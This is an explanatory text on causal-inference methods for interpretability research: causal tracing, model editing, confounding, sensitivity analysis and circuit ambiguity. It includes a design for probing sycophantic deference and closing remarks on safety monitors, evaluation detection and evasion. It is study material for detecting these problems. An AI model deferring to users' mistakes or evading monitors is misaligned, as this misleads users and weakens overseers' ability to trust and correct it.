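Researchers also assign credit to components when they look for where a model stores a fact. *Causal tracing* does this with three runs of the model. The first uses a normal prompt, such as one asking for the city where the Space Needle stands. The second adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so the model no longer gives the right answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores the activations from a few layers to their values from the first run. The *tracing effect* is the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns. For the Space Needle prompt, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54.

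ROME replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, in a layer chosen using average tracing effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing effect for an individual fact predicts where editing that fact works. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried edits at several layers, from the first to the last. They measured success by how much an edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

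At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, whereas the usual assumption predicts a strong positive correlation. At most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then combined the layers in regressions. Average tracing effects and average success both vary between layers, so layer is a potential confounder. The table shows the share of variance in success (R²) that each regression explained. The regression with both layer and tracing effect as predictors allowed the slope for tracing to differ between layers, so positive and negative slopes could not cancel out.

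| Type of edit and method | Layer only | Tracing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false fact, fine-tuning one layer | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Erase a fact, ROME | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Recover a fact from noisy input, fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

For ROME, tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13 or −0.13. Once the regression included layer, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for the edit in the last row. That edit is the most similar to causal tracing because it also starts from a noisy subject and aims for the correct answer.

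Controlling for layer removes most of the small association here but does not reverse its sign. This is the right control for a developer who wants to know whether tracing each fact works better than always editing the layer that works best on average.

The R² of 0.947 exaggerates how much the choice of layer usually matters. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer. Success this close to the maximum also leaves little variation for tracing to predict. On a stricter measure, whether the edit carries over to rephrased prompts, layer explained only 27.9% of the variance for ROME. Adding tracing raised this to 30.3%, a small gain even though layer left more variance unexplained.

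The regressions do not control for differences between facts. Some facts could have stronger tracing effects at every layer and also be harder to overwrite, which would produce a negative correlation at layer 6 even if tracing correctly identified the best layer for each fact. Comparing different layers for the same fact would remove this confounder.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and edit success measure different things. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while an edit succeeds wherever new weights can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. The finding also held in GPT2-XL, on a second data set, and when they located facts by ablating activations instead of restoring them. It casts doubt on using successful edits to confirm where a fact is stored, but it does not show that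 causal tracing misidentifies where activations carry information about the fact.

### The same negation heads on two kinds of text

Ablating one set of heads can also have opposite effects on different data. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that process words such as "not" and "cannot". They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences from templates, with the two sentences in each pair differing only in the negation. For each pair, they calculated

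score = log P(target | affirmative beginning) − log P(target | negated beginning),

where the target is the same word in both cases.

In a ranking of heads on sentences about abilities, such as what someone can or cannot do, the most influential heads were mainly in layers 4 to 6. Replacing these heads' outputs with zeros on the negated sentences raised the score on new sentences from the same template, for all five forms of negation tested. On xNot360, a set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, ablating the same heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755.

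Al Mofael and colleagues treat a higher score as weaker sensitivity to negation. By that convention, the ablation weakened sensitivity on the templates and slightly improved it on natural text. But the convention is doubtful, because a model that understands negation should give the target "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which produces a positive score. The average score for capitals was 2.04, so negation typically cut the target's probability by a factor of almost eight, yet the paper counts every capitals example as a failure.

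The proposed explanation matches the results only under the opposite convention, where a higher score means better sensitivity. On this explanation, the heads may favour affirmative statements in the templates, so that removing them helps the model respect the negation, whereas in natural text they may amplify words such as "not", so that removing them does harm. Under either convention, the effects on the two data sets have opposite signs, but the convention determines which effect is the improvement.

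The result of a second intervention is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the heads carry an affirmative signal. The researchers copied the heads' outputs from the run on the affirmative sentence into the run on the negated one. Copying every activation would make the two runs identical and bring the score to 0. Copying only these heads' outputs raised the score on the ability sentences, where the average was already positive, which moved the two runs further apart.

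The score on natural text also falls very little, by 0.007, which is less than 1% of the score. The paper's text gives no confidence interval for this change. With 360 pairs, it would be statistically significant only if the changes for individual pairs had a standard deviation below about 0.07.

The heads and the intervention were the same in both tests, so if the reversal is real, the type of text is an effect modifier. But "templates" and "natural text" are broad categories that differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and target words. Even before any ablation, average scores on the templates ranged from −2.26 for sentences about driving vehicles to +3.76 for sentences about what people like. Ablating the same heads separately on each template would show whether the sign of the effect varies among templates.

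## Causal-inference methods for interpretability studies

Confounding is a problem in medicine because doctors cannot observe the same patient with and without a treatment at the same time. Interpretability researchers can make the equivalent comparison by running a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation in the second run, and attributing any difference in the output to that change. This avoids the confounding that comes from comparing different patients, but interpretability studies may still be confounded in other ways.

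If a researcher adds a particular vector at a particular layer, the resulting change in the output on that prompt is the effect of adding that vector, not of a hidden variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, accepts that such effects have a unique value, because researchers know both the network and the intervention completely. But most claims are about a concept, such as truth or refusal, and the edit supports them only to the extent that the vector represents that concept. Researchers usually obtain the vector by comparing prompts. If every prompt that a model refused was about weapons, the vector combines refusal with weapons, and adding it measures the effect of both together.

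### What an edit identifies

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, score an edit by the harmonic mean of its completeness (how fully the intended property changes) and its selectivity (how well unrelated properties stay the same). An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 therefore scores only 0.45.

An edit that promotes a word can make the model less likely to choose it over a competitor. Suppose a model would complete "The key ... on the table" with "is", and a researcher wants "are". At the last layer, a word's logit is the dot product of the activation and that word's output vector, plus a constant. If the output vector is (1, 0) for "are" and (2, 0) for "is", moving the activation by (1, 0) raises the logit of "are" by 1 and the logit of "is" by 2, so the edit favors "is". One method avoids this by moving the activation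 along the difference between the two output vectors. This changes the verb reliably, but because it pushes the output words directly, success is weak evidence that the model's own representation of singular and plural has changed.

An edit can also create activations that the network never produces on real text. When Khorasani and colleagues fed models weighted averages of word embeddings instead of embeddings of actual words, the models' output quickly stopped being fluent, even without any other edit. Large steering vectors and ablation with zeros carry a similar risk. Copying values from another real prompt reduces this risk, although the copied values may still combine unnaturally with the rest of the activation.

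Finally, the effect on each prompt is exact, but the prompts are a sample. The average effect depends on their mix of topics and formats, as the steering results for different answer letters showed. Rerunning the network on the same prompts does not show what would happen on others.

### A working sequence

These steps put the main remedies in the order in which a study needs them.

1. State the estimand, including the prompts it covers. For a causal claim, also state the exact edit and what stays fixed. "The model represents honesty" is not an estimand, but "the average change in the log odds of a true answer when we remove this direction at layer 20, on short factual questions" is.
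2. Draw a causal diagram. It should include where the prompts came from, who or what wrote them, and their format, length and topic, as well as the relevant parts of the network.
3. Choose the controls from the diagram, using the back-door criterion. For a total effect, leave out mediators, such as later layers, and colliders. The same applies to filtering the data, for instance by the model's answer.
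4. Check overlap. Adjustment cannot help if, say, every type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark.
5. Create any missing overlap by crossing the factors, or by writing matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable of interest.
6. Run negative controls, which should show no effect, and a positive control, which should show a clear one.
7. Report the effect in each subgroup, with its sign, before giving any average or absolute value.
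8. Repeat the study with new prompts, random seeds and models, and calculate the uncertainty over whichever of these the conclusion generalises to. Four models provide only four data points about model size, however many prompts each one answers.
9. Fix the thresholds, the exclusions and the wording of the possible conclusions before collecting the data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous negative control. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because the analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent control in interpretability is to apply a method to a network with random weights.

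*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews clearly beat guessing at every layer, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the input embeddings of Pythia-160M explained about 45% of the variance, and passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this only to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones.

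Despite these results, the trained layers can still contain information about sentiment. Much of that information is in the words themselves and survives random processing, so comparing trained and random networks measures what training added. The comparison does little to protect against confounding, because a trained network may represent a prompt's format better than a random one does, and a probe that detects format would then pass the test.

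*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studied a transformer with 25.7 million parameters whose training data included Simpson's-paradox problems, in which a correlation and the causal effect had opposite signs. On new confounded problems, the model's answers followed the correlation, although a probe could read the causal structure from its activations. Xun fixed every threshold and wrote the possible conclusions before collecting the corresponding data, and stored a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does.

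Copying activations between matched runs restored 89% of the intended change in behaviour at the best location. Adding a linear direction there worked much less well. It reduced the measure of unwanted pull towards the correlation from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, but the threshold for success was 0.08. Without that threshold, the paper could easily have reported this fall of almost a third as a partial success. The final experiments took only 4.22 hours on one consumer graphics processor, so advance planning need not make a study expensive. A hash does not prove when a file was written, so the record also needs a date that outsiders can confirm.

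### Sensitivity to an unmeasured confounder

Researchers cannot always cross or match the factors, and they can never be sure they have measured every confounder. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) derives a measure of this strength for linear regression from the omitted-variable formula.

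Let R_X be the share of the variance in X that the missing confounder explains, after accounting for the measured controls. Let R_Y be the share of the remaining variance in Y that it explains, after accounting for X and the controls. The confounder can reduce the estimated effect of X to zero when

√(R_Y × R_X / (1 − R_X)) = f, where f = |t| / √df.

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. If the confounder explains the same share R of both variables, the left side becomes R / √(1 − R). Solving for R gives the *robustness value*:

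RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

A confounder that explains more than this share of both X and Y, and acts in the right direction, reverses the sign of the estimate, while one that explains less of both cannot bring the estimate to zero.

In the kidney-stone data, the overall difference of −0.046 between open surgery and the keyhole procedure has a t-value of −1.52 with 698 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.058 and the robustness value is 5.6%. Stone size explains 27.3% of the variance in treatment but only 4.2% of the remaining variance in success. Because one share is above the robustness value and the other is below it, the first formula is needed to tell whether stone size could account for the difference. Its left side is √(0.042 × 0.273 / 0.727) = 0.126, more than twice f, so the bias is more than twice as large as the original difference. This is why controlling for stone size turns −0.046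 into +0.054.

The adjusted estimate is not much more secure. Its robustness value is 5.7%, so the surgeon's experience could reverse the conclusion again if it explained 6% of the remaining variance in both treatment and success.

Whether such a confounder is plausible depends on the subject. In *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett analyse a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people who had been physically harmed in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace. The estimate is 0.097, with a t-value of 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of 13.9%. They judge this figure by comparing the missing confounder with measured ones. A confounder as strong as gender would lower the estimate to no less than 0.075, and one three times as strong to no less than 0.030. But a confounder only a fifth as strong as home village could make it negative,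 at −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues consider this unlikely because village was by far the most important influence on both harm and attitudes. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that such measures usually depend on judgements about plausibility.

Collecting more data does not make an estimate more robust to confounding. If the Darfur study had reached the same t-value with a hundred times as many degrees of freedom, its robustness value would have been 1.5%. Researchers can often run thousands of prompts, so interpretability studies can easily produce highly significant associations that a weak confounder could explain.

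The method is most useful when researchers can observe a property but cannot set it, as when they regress reward scores on features of naturally occurring responses, or a model's behaviour on features of existing questions. It is less useful when they can write matched prompts, because varying X directly is better than estimating how wrong an observational comparison might be. It also does not help when the data lack overlap. If the confounder determines X completely, R_X is 1, so the formula divides by zero and the possible bias has no limit.

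The calculation also assumes that the regression should include the missing variable. It treats a mediator, a collider or an artificial mixture of X and Z like a confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that adding controls indiscriminately can create or increase bias. The method is poorly suited to the individual weights of a probe, because they are not estimates of effects.

Sensitivity analysis needs a correction when prompts come in groups. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) covers studies in which everyone in a group has the same value of X. In a survey about climate policy, X was how exposed each respondent's county was to rising sea levels. Only 32% of the remaining variance in opinion was between counties, and a county-level confounder cannot explain the rest. Accounting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

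The same correction would apply to prompts built from many templates if all the prompts from one template had the same label. It would not help a study with only two data sets, one for each label, because the label accounts for every difference between them.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Several research programmes apply causal ideas to neural networks, and they disagree about how specific an explanation should be. *Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen component. The researcher must choose the type of component, and Aaron Mueller and colleagues argue in a 2024 survey of this work that neurons, attention heads, directions and larger subspaces suit different goals. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that how precisely a study must identify its variables depends on its goal. Classification needs only a description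 that keeps the classes linearly separable, and steering may need only the subspace that contains a concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variable.

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two. A researcher finds the activations that seem to hold this partial sum and copies them from a run on 4 + 5 + 6 into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, which Distributed Alignment Search is designed to maximise.

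High accuracy shows that the algorithm predicts the effects of these swaps, but a different algorithm might predict them equally well. This problem is worse when researchers can freely choose how the algorithm's variables correspond to activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Denis Sutter and colleagues in which causal abstraction produced explanations even for random networks. Allowing only simple correspondences, such as linear ones, limits the choice, but this is an assumption about the network and needs its own justification.

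Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it they found 85 perfect circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave the right answers after they removed everything else. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates. They then used interchange interventions to test just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

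The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Preferring the simplest circuit did not identify a unique one.

Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so these tasks provide unusually little evidence for separating the candidate explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more varied tasks, so the counts may not carry over to them. However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales must show why.

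An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how better interventions can help. Two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing A leaves the output unchanged, and so does removing B. By the usual test for circuits, A alone, B alone and the two together all explain the network perfectly, and simplicity cannot decide between A and B. Setting one neuron to 1 while the input is 0 separates the three explanations:

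| | Output when A is set to 1 | Output when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with both | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both neurons predicts both results. The backup heads in GPT-2 raise the same problem on a larger scale, but there nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

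The paper treats this as one of four ways an interpretability result can fail. The others are estimation error, candidate explanations that all fit poorly, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Adding prompts reduces only estimation error, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) addresses by analyzing the variance between results. If the evidence does not distinguish between several circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, or at least describing what they have in common.

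Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this ambiguity matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Ambiguity between explanations of a network is similarly harmless only if they make the same predictions about everything a researcher wants to predict. In the example with A and B, the explanations make the same predictions for normal inputs but different ones for edits, so someone who plans to edit the network needs to know which one is right.

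### A design for a sycophancy probe

A researcher who wants to show that a direction represents a model's deference to the user might simply compare prompts where the model repeated a user's mistake with prompts where it did not. The resulting direction could instead represent uncertainty, since a model may give in more often on hard questions. It could also represent error, because every case of giving in is a wrong answer.

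A better study starts by defining deference. Each prompt asks a factual question with two possible answers and mentions that someone favours one of them. Let m be the log probability of the suggested answer minus the log probability of the other. Deference is then

d = m(the user suggests the answer) − m(an unnamed person suggests it).

The subtraction removes the effect of merely mentioning an answer. The suggestion is right in half of the prompts, so deference moves the model towards the correct answer in those prompts and away from it in the others.

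The study's predictive estimand is the correlation, on new topics and with new wording, between d and the probe's reading just before the model answers the user. Its causal estimand is the average fall in m when the researcher replaces the direction's value on the user's prompt with its value on the matched prompt about the unnamed person.

In the causal diagram, the difficulty and topic of a question can affect both the activations and d. The researcher can measure difficulty by asking each question without a suggestion and recording the model's confidence in the right answer. The length and tone of the response come after the activation, so the researcher should not control for them. The researcher also should not keep only the prompts that the model answered wrongly. Ignorance and deference both cause errors, which makes error a collider, so among the wrong answers a deference probe could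 look like a confidence probe.

Overlap requires both high-deference and low-deference questions at each level of difficulty. If the model never defers on easy questions, the conclusion can apply only to harder ones.

The design uses 600 questions, 100 on each of six topics. Each question appears with a right and a wrong suggestion, from both the user and the unnamed person. Every version is written in multiple-choice and free-text format, with three wordings of each. The researcher trains the probe on four topics and two wordings and tests it on the other two topics and the third wording. That leaves 800 prompts with a suggestion from the user for the interventions (200 questions × 2 suggestions × 2 formats).

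One negative control copies the direction's value from a prompt that differs only in the user's name. Another repeats the main swap along 99 random directions. As a positive control, the researcher swaps the whole activation at that layer and position. If this does not change m, the model's deference does not depend on the activation there, so a null result for the direction means little.

| Runs for each model | Calculation | Number |
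|---|---|---|
| Questions without a suggestion | 600 × 2 formats | 1,200 |
| Crossed prompts | 600 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 14,400 |
| Prompts with a different user name | 200 × 2 × 2 | 800 |
| Edited runs | 800 × (3 + 99) | 81,600 |
| Total | | 98,000 |

Three models need 294,000 runs. If the two answers to each question begin with different tokens, each run needs to predict only one token. With 8 billion parameters, prompts of 150 tokens and about two operations per parameter per token, the total is about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about two hours. Writing and checking the questions would probably cost more than the computing. Using 19 random directions instead of 99 would cut the runs per model to 34,000, but would raise the smallest possible p-value from 0.01 to 0.05.

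Sensitivity analysis suits this case because nobody can assign difficulty or familiarity to a question at random. The researcher averages the results for each of the 200 test questions, then regresses d on the probe's reading, difficulty and topic. With a t-value of 6 and 196 degrees of freedom, for example, f would be 6/√196 = 0.43 and the robustness value 35%. The researcher could then compare the missing confounder's strength with that of difficulty, as Cinelli and colleagues did with gender.

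The final report should give each result separately for right and wrong suggestions, for the two formats and for each model.

| Result | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Average deference d | It is near zero and hardly varies, so there is nothing to predict |
| Correlation of the probe's reading with d | It is positive for wrong suggestions and negative for right ones, so the probe tracks error |
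| The same correlation among questions of similar difficulty | It vanishes, so the probe tracks uncertainty |
| Fall in m after the swap along the direction | It is no larger than for random directions, or m rises |
| Fall in m after the swap from a prompt with another name | It is as large as the fall after the main swap |
| Robustness value | A confounder no stronger than difficulty could remove the association |

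Even a good result could reflect a change in how the model reacts to first-person statements in general, because the user's prompts state a belief in the first person and the matched prompts do not. Adding prompts in which the user states a belief about an unrelated topic would test this.

### When prediction is enough

Not every study needs all nine steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them. Researchers who had to draw a diagram and set thresholds before looking at any activations would miss patterns they hadn't thought to look for. Exploration becomes a problem when researchers use the prompts that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it.

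Neel Nanda and colleagues argue more broadly for lighter standards, in an approach they call pragmatic interpretability. They propose judging methods by their success on measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal, whether or not the methods reveal how the network works. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task is informative about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail on the goal. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that failed when the type of data changed.

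The omitted-variable formula shows that each side is right about a different task. An explanation of what X does needs only b, the effect of X on Y, but a monitor that only has to predict Y from X can use the whole slope, b + ad, including the part ad that comes from the confounder. Removing that part could make the monitor's predictions worse. For example, a probe that recognises evaluations by their format detects them well as long as they keep that format.

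But the monitor's accuracy depends on d, the relationship between X and the confounder, which can change even if the network doesn't. Xun's study included a detector meant to switch on the correction when a problem was confounded. It passed its calibration test, but on new problems it responded to none of the 2,400 outputs that needed correction and to about 7% of those that didn't.

Regularly testing a monitor on data from the setting where it runs, including attempts to evade it, is therefore more important than having a causal diagram. The stricter standards apply again if developers steer the model along the monitor's direction or train the model to lower the monitor's score, because predictive accuracy does not show what these interventions will do.
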